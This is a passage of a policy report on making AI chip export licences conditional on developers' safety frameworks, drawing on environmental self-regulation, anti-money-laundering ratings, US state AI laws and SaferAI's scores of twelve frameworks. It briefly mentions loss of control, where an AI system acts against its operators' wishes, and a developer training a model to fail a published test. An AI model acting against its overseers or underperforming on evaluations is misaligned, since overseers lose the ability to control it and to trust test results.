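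Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members of the programme. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude only that they found no sign that the programme sped up its members' progress. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% and improved faster after 1990, but members improved at about the same pace as before.

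There are several reasons for caution. The study measures emissions but not accidents or worker safety, which the codes also covered. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

If careful and careless companies all adopt the same standard, outsiders can lose a way of telling them apart, and the careless companies can gain some protection from criticism. The same could happen in AI if exporters accept every published framework as sufficient. A chip condition would have one clear advantage, though, because a company that needs computing power has more to lose if denied chips than a chemical company has if expelled from a trade body.

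The association later tightened the programme. An industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that the association had replaced the codes with a modernised management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Coglianese and Nash write in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that by the mid-2000s members also needed outside verification of the management system. King and Lenox's data end before these changes, so their result applies to the programme without outside checks.

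### State laws that required pollution plans

The most favourable evidence comes from laws with modest requirements. Massachusetts required companies that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how they used them and write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner had to certify each plan. Companies could keep their plans from the public and had no legal duty to carry them out. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

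Massachusetts claimed part of the credit for a 41% fall in its companies' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states without comparable laws also cut toxic emissions faster than the national average, so a proper test had to compare plants across states. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made this comparison using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and the adoption of planning laws of this general kind by 14 states during the 1990s. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants. Coglianese and Nash report the difference as nearly 60,000 pounds of toxic chemicals compared with similar facilities. Plants under the laws were also more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

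This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and the sample is much larger than any available for AI. But it relies on emissions that the plants reported themselves. Measuring total emissions in pounds also counts a mild chemical the same as a dangerous one, a problem King and Lenox's weighting avoids. States that passed such laws may also have differed from other states in ways that are hard to control for.

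*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) examined a broader set of state pollution-prevention programmes, including technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. The study followed nearly 6,500 facilities for 16 years and dealt separately with pollutants that other rules already covered. The programmes reduced a facility's average annual releases by 11% to 15%. Some of the benefit spread to facilities in states without a programme, mainly through contacts within an industry. However, fees and penalties affected only releases of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

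The most likely reason planning laws worked is that many plants had cheap improvements available and had never looked for them. Using less of a chemical, for example, can save a company money. Some AI safeguards may be similar, and a company that had never run a dangerous-capability evaluation might well find problems it wanted to fix if it ran one. But the planning laws provide little evidence about whether a company would hold back a finished model that its competitors were about to match.

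### Certificates that buyers demand

In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their suppliers to be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. This is close to a chip condition, since a powerful business partner makes a valuable relationship conditional on having a management system. The standard requires a facility to set its own environmental goals, assess its progress and correct problems, but does not guarantee any particular level of performance.

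Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities in four sectors by Richard Andrews and colleagues. Andrews's team compared facilities that adopted a formal system because a customer demanded it with facilities that had neither a system nor such a demand. Managers in the first group reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but the two groups did not differ significantly in other areas. The managers were assessing their own facilities, and those who had just installed a system for an important customer had some reason to rate it favorably.

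Aravind and Christmann (2011) measured how thoroughly facilities had put ISO 14001 into practice and found that certified facilities as a whole performed no better environmentally than uncertified ones. Certified facilities with high-quality implementation did perform better, but those with low-quality implementation were not significantly different from uncertified facilities. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains low-quality implementation as investing little time or money in maintaining and updating the environmental management system.

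This is probably the clearest evidence of decoupling in any of these industries. Thorough implementation may not have caused the better performance, because a company that takes the environment seriously is likely to implement thoroughly and also perform better. Still, an exporter could have learned almost nothing from the certificate alone about which facilities were cleaner.

A certificate can also be badly wrong. In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certification company, certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, an international labour standard that includes health and safety. RINA relied on inspections by a local partner. On 11 September a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but safety audits are meant to catch blocked exits.

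The disaster illustrates a problem that Coglianese and Lazer raised nine years earlier, though a single case can't show how often certificates mislead buyers. Companies usually choose and pay their own certifiers, which gives the certifiers a reason to be lenient, so the regulator has to check the certifier as well as the company. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing these incentives can make auditors report more honestly.

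### The Financial Action Task Force

The cases so far concern companies. The best comparison for a condition on states, such as the one Trager and colleagues propose, is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. The Task Force publishes 40 Recommendations on the laws, powers and institutions a country should have. Experts from other governments and international organisations assess whether each country has them.

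Under a method that the Task Force adopted in 2013, assessors give each country two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, they rate whether the country has the laws and institutions that each of the 40 Recommendations calls for, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. For effectiveness, they rate 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. These outcomes include whether the authorities prosecute money launderers, whether banks report suspicious transactions, and whether criminals can hide behind shell companies.

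The effectiveness rating takes much more judgement. The country has to demonstrate its results with evidence such as case files and figures on investigations, convictions and confiscated assets. The assessors then visit, usually for about two weeks, and interview police, prosecutors, regulators, banks and other private companies. They weigh what they find against the country's risks. Twenty convictions might be a good result in a small country with little financial crime but a poor one in a major banking centre. Delegates from other countries can challenge the proposed ratings before the Task Force adopts the report.

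The gap between compliance on paper and results can be very large. In a review published in April 2022, the Task Force reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations on paper, up from 36% in 2012. But on identifying who really owns and controls companies, about 52% of countries had the necessary laws and structures, and only 9% were achieving the intended result.

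Decoupling explains only part of this gap. A new law takes years to produce investigations and convictions, and some governments lack the money or trained staff to enforce the laws they pass. A country could also raise its technical ratings between full evaluations by passing laws, while its effectiveness ratings usually stayed the same until assessors returned. The Task Force began a new round of evaluations in 2024 with more emphasis on effectiveness, so the gap may have changed since the 2022 review.

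The Task Force puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", and banks elsewhere tend to treat business with those countries as riskier. It asks governments to apply stronger measures to the few countries on its "black list", and these measures can almost shut those countries out of ordinary finance. Poor ratings for effectiveness can lead to a review for listing even if a country's laws are in order. To leave the grey list, a country must complete an agreed action plan, and assessors visit to confirm that the reforms are under way and likely to last.

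The rise from 36% to 76% suggests that the threat of losing financial access can persuade governments to change their laws, although the Task Force has no comparison group of countries that didn't face the threat. The ownership figures suggest that changing practice is much harder. A single rating based on laws would have hidden most of that shortfall. An exporter could likewise assess a recipient's written commitments separately from its practice, and base the next licence on evidence of what the recipient has done. It would have fewer events to count, because an AI company may cross a serious capability threshold only once, while a country may investigate hundreds of money-laundering cases in a year.

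### What the better results had in common

The evidence is strongest for outside measurement. Officials tested meat for Salmonella, and Bui and Kapon found that fees and penalties changed behaviour only where monitoring was easy. Yet Responsible Care brought no visible improvement, even though its members reported to the same federal register as the plants in Bennear's study. Measurement seems insufficient if nobody acts on the figures.

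King and Lenox attribute the weakness of Responsible Care to the lack of explicit sanctions, and contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to regulate themselves. The institute's assessors examined plants, and it twice disclosed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research concluding that the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation shielded them from some of the competition that chemical companies faced. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from government or campaigners, often use third parties to check compliance, and have a way to revise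 their rules.

Companies covered by the Massachusetts law carried out plans that they were free to ignore, which suggests that sanctions are not always necessary. A plausible explanation, based on the two-stage model, is that penalties for not following a plan matter less when the plan saves money and much more when following it is expensive. Many of the researchers and officials at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe doubted that management requirements alone could produce large investments or a change of business strategy. They thought those changes would require rules mandating specific technologies or results.

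A framework condition would therefore be most likely to work for safeguards that a recipient had neglected but could adopt cheaply. For expensive safeguards, the exporter could threaten a greater loss than the chemical association ever did, but it would need strong enough evidence to justify carrying out the threat. There is no equivalent of the emissions register, so the exporter would have to get most of that evidence from dangerous-capability evaluations and incident reports, which the recipient usually produces.

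## Choosing who is covered and what the framework must say

A framework condition can change how AI models are trained only if it binds the companies that train them. The company that buys the chips often doesn't train models itself. It may be a data centre operator that rents computing power to many tenants, including the AI developer. If the licence required only the buyer to have a framework, the operator could comply by publishing one about models it does not make, without the developer committing to anything.

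American state laws on frontier AI leave such operators out on purpose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses or hosts other companies' models, or builds applications on them. If an exporter copied this definition into the licence of such an operator, the condition would not apply to that operator.

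### A threshold based on the number of chips

The simplest rule covers every order above a certain size. In early 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted a worldwide licensing system that worked this way, although its reported conditions concerned security and investment rather than model safety. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have gone through a quick review. Anyone ordering more would have needed clearance from the department before applying for a licence, and would have had to disclose their business activities and possibly accept inspections by American officials.

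Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have had to provide government-to-government assurances, according to a Reuters story carried by Republic World (2026). Freifeld (2026) reported that, for 200,000 chips or more, the department considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

The draft never became a rule. It appeared on a government website on 26 February as "pending review", under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". On 13 March the site listed it as withdrawn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an official said all the discussions had been preliminary. Three days later the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, which was a separate initiative and not a replacement, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

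The three numbers are still useful for working out where a framework condition should start. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 100,000 chips perform 10²⁰ per second and reach 10²⁶ in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At that rate, the same run takes about six days with 200,000 chips and a little over three years with 1,000.

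These times would double at half the assumed speed, but they suggest that neither end of the draft's scale is a good place to start. A developer willing to train for 90 days would need about 13,000 chips, so a condition that began at 100,000 would miss many buyers that could train a frontier model. One that began at 1,000 would include many that could not train one in a practical length of time. The 35,000 GB300s or equivalent that the United States approved for G42 could finish the run in about 33 days.

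A threshold set as a number of chips also goes out of date as chips get faster. American rules usually avoid this by adding up the chips' total processing performance. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let many buyers receive up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year under a simple exception, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power sets a threshold of 12 million units, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that this rule counts data centres together if a network lets them share resources and balance workloads as a single whole, to stop operators from staying under the limit by dividing their capacity among several sites.

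An exporter can check a chip threshold against shipping records without having to trust the recipient, but can learn little from the number of chips about how they are used. Two operators with 20,000 chips each would face the same condition even if one rented them all to an AI laboratory and the other to companies running finished models.

### A threshold based on the developer

The alternative is to define the developers that matter and cover them wherever they get their computing power. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, has to publish a framework. Morrison Foerster's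 *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York had planned to identify large developers by computing power but switched to California's revenue test.

The revenue test protects small companies from paperwork, which is a reasonable aim for a state legislature, but it suits an exporter less well because a foreign laboratory with government funding could buy tens of thousands of chips while earning very little. The rule on affiliates would probably not count the government's budget as the laboratory's revenue. An exporter could drop the test, because a company that can pay for 13,000 advanced chips can also afford to write a framework.

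Critics have objected that computing thresholds miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. The definition probably also leaves out a company that modifies another developer's powerful open-weight model using little computing power, because that company has not itself used 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future.

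From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. An exporter would find verification hardest because, although chip shipments leave customs records, the developer is often the only party that knows how much computing power went into a model.

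### A clause that operators pass on to tenants

A tenant clause combines the two approaches. The exporter licenses the operator, which it can identify, and the license lets the operator supply large amounts of computing power only to developers that accept the framework condition.

American rules against diversion offer partial precedents. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the final recipient of some shipments would have had to certify that it would not transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside 18 allied destinations. JD Supra notes that above 253 million units of processing performance, or about 16,000 H100s, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have needed the certification before the first shipment. The Bureau went further in November 2026 with a rule that applies to computing power a data centre supplies "directly or indirectly" to the companies it restricts, so going through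 a reseller does not remove the need for a licence. Both rules are about who the tenant is, and a framework condition would add a requirement about how the tenant develops AI.

The clause should use a measure that the operator can apply without inspecting its customers' work. Chip-hours would be suitable, because operators usually need to track them for billing. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million chip-hours. An exporter could require the operator to report any tenant that uses a tenth of that, 2.8 million chip-hours, within twelve months, which is roughly 320 chips running all year. The tenant would then declare whether it or its affiliates had trained, or planned to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations on any chips at all. If so, it would have to sign an undertaking to the exporter to follow a published framework, and the operator would have to stop supplying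 it if it did not sign.

The reporting level has to be well below the level at which the framework duty begins, because a developer can rent from several operators at once. Four operators might each host a quarter of a frontier training run without having reason to think the tenant was near the threshold, but the exporter could add their reports together. The exporter would still miss computing power from chips outside its control, so it would partly depend on the tenant's declaration being honest.

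The operator should not have to judge the quality of a tenant's framework, because it would have the same conflict of interest as a chipmaker vouching for a customer. Its duties should be limited to those it can carry out from its own records: counting chip-hours, identifying the tenant and its owners, collecting the undertaking, and stopping service when the exporter tells it to. That last duty could give the exporter more leverage than it has over a company that owns its chips, because an operator can cut off a tenant within hours.

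The clause must also state which of the tenant's models it covers. If it covered only models trained on the licensed chips, a developer could train its most dangerous model elsewhere and use the licensed chips for routine work. If it covered every model the developer makes, a developer that rented a small share of its computing power from one operator would have to run its whole business under the exporter's terms, and might rent from someone else instead. A reasonable compromise is to cover all of a tenant's frontier models, but only if its use of the licensed chips exceeds a substantial threshold.

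Operators will object that the clause drives away customers, and some will go to data centres with chips from other suppliers. The exporter can limit the loss by applying the clause to every licensed operator at once, so that none gains by being lax. It could also give existing tenants time to comply, like the 90 days in the Bureau's November rule.

### What existing laws demand

A licence could impose any of four requirements on the developer. The weakest is to publish a framework of any kind. A stronger requirement is to publish one that covers specified subjects. The third, stronger still, is to follow the published framework. The strictest is to meet safety standards that the government sets, whatever the developer's own framework contains.

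CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as an emerging point of consensus among rules for frontier AI. The American state laws list the subjects a framework must cover and require companies to follow the framework. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models does the same in more detail for the companies that sign it.

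| Text | Required contents | Duty to follow the framework | Regular independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Measurable risk tiers, tests for whether a risk is acceptable, safeguards, responsibilities | Yes, for signatories | No, but outside testing of many models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | Ten subjects | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
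| New York, RAISE Act | The same ten, "in detail" | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same ten | Yes | Yearly | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

California's ten subjects include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of model weights, and risks from models that the company uses internally. But SB 53 requires the company only to describe how it "approaches" each one. A company could arguably meet this requirement by writing that it commissions outside assessments "where appropriate", even if it never commissioned any. New York's *S. 8828* requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects. That gives the state's regulator somewhat better grounds to reject a vague description, although the law does not define how much detail is enough.

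The EU code is more demanding on thresholds. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company still chooses the tiers, so the code does not set a fixed safety standard. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show the EU in another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the riskiest models.

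In Illinois, companies must also pay for an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the law in July 2026 and that it takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version of the law, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delayed the framework and audit duties until January 2028.

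New York and Illinois also have a rule that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. It contains nothing about safety, but an exporter could copy the mechanism and require a current, complete framework as part of the filing.

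The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just exceeds $500 million, and far less for the leading companies. New York's legislature had earlier set its maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million. An earlier and stricter proposal in California would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, SB 53 penalizes failure to carry out the plan, but a company might willingly pay the penalty to avoid delaying a major launch. Losing access to chips would be a much larger penalty, so an exporter could use similar wording and expect it to have more effect.

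No American state has yet set the safety standards that AI companies must meet. California took a step towards this on 18 November 2026, when its government published recommendations for the next stage of its law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Under the proposal, companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

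The legislature has not enacted these proposals. But the governor has signed two bills that would help put them into practice, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and another on a register of AI auditors. A mid-2026 California Assembly committee analysis describes a plan for a state commission to write two sets of criteria for auditors. One set would test whether a system met California's existing legal requirements, and the other whether it went substantially beyond them. An exporter that wanted fixed standards could eventually refer to criteria like these instead of writing its own.

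### Wording that allows paper compliance

A duty to follow a framework constrains a company only if the framework makes firm commitments. If the framework says the company "may consider" further safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, the company can hold a short meeting, decide against them and release the model without violating the framework. An exporter would have no violation to punish, even with a complete record of the meeting.

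A promise to release a model only if the remaining risk is "acceptable" does not set a firm limit unless the framework defines that word. Without a definition, the company can decide what it means after seeing the test results, when it has already spent heavily on the model and announced a launch date. The definition has to exist before the test and refer to something a second person could check, such as a score or the failure of an outside team to get past the safeguards.

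Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without them. This exception has some merit, because one company's restraint may achieve little once the dangerous capability is available elsewhere. But the company usually judges for itself whether the rival's model is similar and whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, with little access to either. If two companies have the same exception, one could lower its safeguards because it wrongly believes the other has caught up, and the other could then cite that launch as a reason to lower its own. A licence could keep the exception but require the company to send its evidence to the exporter and get consent before relying on it.

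A developer that is free to revise its framework can undo every other clause. Several companies have weakened their commitments this way, and SB 53 would not have prevented it. The law gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and its reasons. A company could therefore adopt a weaker framework, launch a model under it the next day and explain the change four weeks later. New York copied the 30-day deadline, and the engrossed Illinois bill includes it too. The launch might still violate the law if the company made misleading statements about its framework, but SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

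### Turning a weak clause into a testable one

The following clause is invented, but it combines the kinds of wording described above:

> If testing indicates that a model may have concerning cyber capabilities, we may consider additional safeguards before deployment, as appropriate, taking into account the practices of other developers.

It is difficult to imagine evidence that would prove a company had broken this promise. A testable version might read:

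> Before anyone outside the testing team uses a new model, the head of security will run version 3 of the cyber test in Annex A. If the model completes five or more of the 20 tasks, or if the head of security cannot finish the test, the company will restrict the model to the testing team until every safeguard in Annex B is working. The head of security will send the exporter the result within two working days. The company will keep the full test logs and the signed decision to lift the restriction for five years.

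The new clause has a threshold (five of 20 tasks), an action (restricting the model), a deadline (two working days), a responsible person (the head of security) and a record (the logs and the signed decision). If any of these is missing, the company has an easy excuse. For example, it can claim to be about to act if there is no deadline, and each department can say it thought another was responsible if no role is named. The numbers are only for illustration, though the five-year period comes from SB 53, which requires developers to keep for five years an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

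The clause also covers two cases that weaker frameworks leave open. The restriction applies even if the head of security cannot finish the test, so the company gains nothing from an inconclusive result. OpenAI applied the same standard to Astra. The restriction also begins before the model is used more widely inside the company, since a model can cause harm before any customer has access to it.

A drafter can check a clause by imagining two strangers separately judging from the company's records whether it complied. If they could reasonably disagree, the clause needs more work. The example clause would still fail in some cases. It does not define a "new" model, so a company might describe a much more capable version as an update. The clause could instead cover any version that received more than a set amount of further training. It also does not require the testers to try hard, and a weak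 attempt would produce a reassuring score.

The exact tasks may have to stay confidential, because a published test could help attackers or let a developer train its model to fail. The company can still publish the threshold, the action and the responsible role in its framework, and give Annex A only to the exporter. SB 53 similarly lets a company redact trade secrets and security details but requires it to describe what it removed and why.

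### The case against rigid wording

Precise clauses can fail because tests of AI models go out of date, as Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge did. If a licence depended on a test that every new model passes, it would restrict all new models, including harmless ones, or the exporter would start to ignore the result. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that policymakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait.

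Precision also discourages companies from making promises. If a company can lose its chips for breaking a promise, its lawyers have good reason to remove every promise it might be unable to keep. The exporter could end up with a framework that requires so little that the company can easily comply. This is probably the more serious objection, because better tests would not solve it.

Dated versions of the framework are a good way to deal with outdated tests. The licence would name the version in force, and the company could propose a change at any time by sending the exporter the new text, a comparison with the old one and a reason for each difference. Changes that strengthened a safeguard would take effect immediately. A change that weakened one would take effect after, say, 30 days, unless the exporter objected, and any model already in testing would stay under the old version. When a company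 replaced a test, it would run both tests once on the same model so the exporter could see whether the new one was easier.

The distinction between stronger and weaker changes matters because a 30-day wait for each of the five versions that Anthropic published between February and July 2026 would have taken up most of that period and delayed harmless corrections along with important changes. The company would therefore have to label each change, and a false label would violate the licence. The exporter would also need staff who could read the comparison within 30 days. If nobody read it, silence would count as consent and the notice period would achieve little.

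Dated versions do not stop a company from promising too little in its first framework, so the licence also needs a few non-negotiable minimum terms. The exporter could require at least one measurable threshold each for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, a restriction that applies automatically when a model reaches a threshold, and a named executive who must sign before the restriction ends. The company would still propose the tests and the scores. It could satisfy these terms with thresholds that are far too high, but the exporter could compare them with competitors' thresholds before approving the licence.

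## Reading and scoring a published framework

An official who has only the published framework can start by checking whether it contains the usual parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development, full elicitation during tests, a timetable for evaluations, oversight arrangements, and a procedure for updating the policy. Of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, six contained all nine parts, while Cohere's contained four.

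A licence could require all nine, and an official could check them in an afternoon. But a company can include an element without committing to much. METR credits OpenAI, Meta and Amazon with covering the timing and frequency of their evaluations, but SaferAI, the French non-profit that helped G42 with its framework, gave all three 0% for evaluation frequency. The two groups probably define the element differently. A promise to test before each release gives some information about timing, but SaferAI was looking for a regular schedule, such as every six months.

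### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers the dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and where it sets its thresholds. Risk treatment covers its safeguards and whether it keeps checking that they work. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

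Each criterion receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one that addresses it partially and with little detail gets 25%, and one that meets the highest possible standard gets 100%. Wording such as "we will" scores better than "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning and any relevant quotations for each of the 780 scores.

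| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Elements on METR's list (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 9 |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 9 |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 9 |
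| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 8 |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 6 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 5 |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 5 |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 4 |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | – |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | – |

The scoring standard is deliberately high, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. An exporter may find the bottom row more useful than the median, because it combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion and so shows what companies have already been willing to publish. For governance, the combined score is 75% and the median is 20%. An exporter could reasonably demand better governance terms now, because some company has already written a good version of most of them.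 The combined score for analysis and evaluation is 39%, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do much of it well.

Some provisions were missing from almost all the frameworks. Nine companies scored 0% for a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company stated what probability of disaster it would tolerate. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, was 6%. Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. No company set a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of bypass attempts that may succeed.

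All twelve also scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. An exporter that plans to rely on such reports should put that promise in the licence.

### Scoring one clause

To score well on pausing, a company must commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot show that its safeguards reach the required level. It must also explain how it would pause in time and withdraw a model already in use. G42, for example, wrote that if it cannot achieve the required safeguards against misuse, "the model's deployment must be restricted", and that if it cannot achieve the required security, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused".

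SaferAI gave this 25%. The wording is firm, but G42 would stop development only over a security failure, not because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. G42 also did not describe how it would pause development or when it would withdraw a model. The criterion makes up about 3% of the total, so full marks would have added a little over two points to G42's overall score.

G42 scored 75% for the same sentence on another criterion, which covers only whether the company has defined how it decides to go ahead with a model. That difference is reasonable because the criteria measure different things. xAI's 50% for its policy on pausing is harder to defend. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable", which Stelling and colleagues themselves call heavily hedged. xAI perhaps gained credit for covering systems already in use,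 which G42 did not. But an exporter who wanted to know which company had committed to stopping would probably prefer G42's policy, because it uses "must" where xAI's uses "may".

### What a pass mark would do

An exporter looking for a simple rule might set a pass mark, though Stelling and colleagues do not propose one. If a licence required a score above 20%, Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 and Meta would qualify, and the other eight companies would not. Google DeepMind would fail with a published score of exactly 20%, one point below Meta. Its four dimension scores average 20.5%, so it might pass if the exporter used unrounded figures. A gap this small is unlikely to reflect a real difference in safety.

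The scores are also bunched. Six companies scored between 16% and 21%, so raising the pass mark from 15% to 21% would cut the number of companies above it from nine to three.

An overall score lets a company make up for a serious gap with strengths elsewhere. Meta would pass even though its framework does not mention loss of control. Google DeepMind, the only one of the twelve with tiered thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), would fail, though it describes those thresholds as exploratory. An exporter worried mainly about loss of control would therefore reject the company whose framework covers it more fully. It would do better to ignore the total and set a minimum score for each of the few criteria it cares about most, such as pausing and outside audit.

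Most of the twelve companies are American, so an export condition would barely affect them. Leaving aside Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google, the rule would matter mainly for G42, Naver of South Korea and Cohere of Canada. Only G42 would pass, and SaferAI helped write its framework.

### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI discloses its work for G42 and publishes its reasoning, so others can check the scores. But the overlap affected at least one score. G42 received 50% for having outsiders validate its account of how harm could occur, because it had consulted METR and SaferAI. That score adds one point to G42's total of 24, and G42 would pass without it. Advisers who know what raters look for can also help a company include it, which is probably the larger advantage. An exporter could bar anyone who has advised a company from scoring its framework, much as the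 January 2026 chip rule bars laboratories with a stake in the sale.

Scoring also takes judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Their reviewers worked from an existing set of scores, so the process could not measure how often two people scoring separately would agree. The two researchers who scored companies on the White House commitments often disagreed, even over yes-or-no questions. Careful reviewers can also miss changes to a framework. In its summary, SaferAI praises Google DeepMind for the number of governance bodies it names, but SaferAI's own comparison of versions shows that the company had since removed the names.

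AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, ranked the companies differently, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, because AI Lab Watch also counts things like safety research and the reports that accompany new models, while SaferAI looked only at commitments in the frameworks. In those commitments, Meta was more explicit about how harm could occur and how it would monitor released models, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

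Scope may not be the whole explanation. The Future of Life Institute graded frameworks separately in July 2026, under the same four headings as SaferAI, and still placed Google DeepMind slightly above Meta. However, its reviewers read newer versions of the frameworks than SaferAI's did.

The scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which Anthropic dates to May 2025. That score includes a mark of 50% for a commitment to pause that the company has since dropped.

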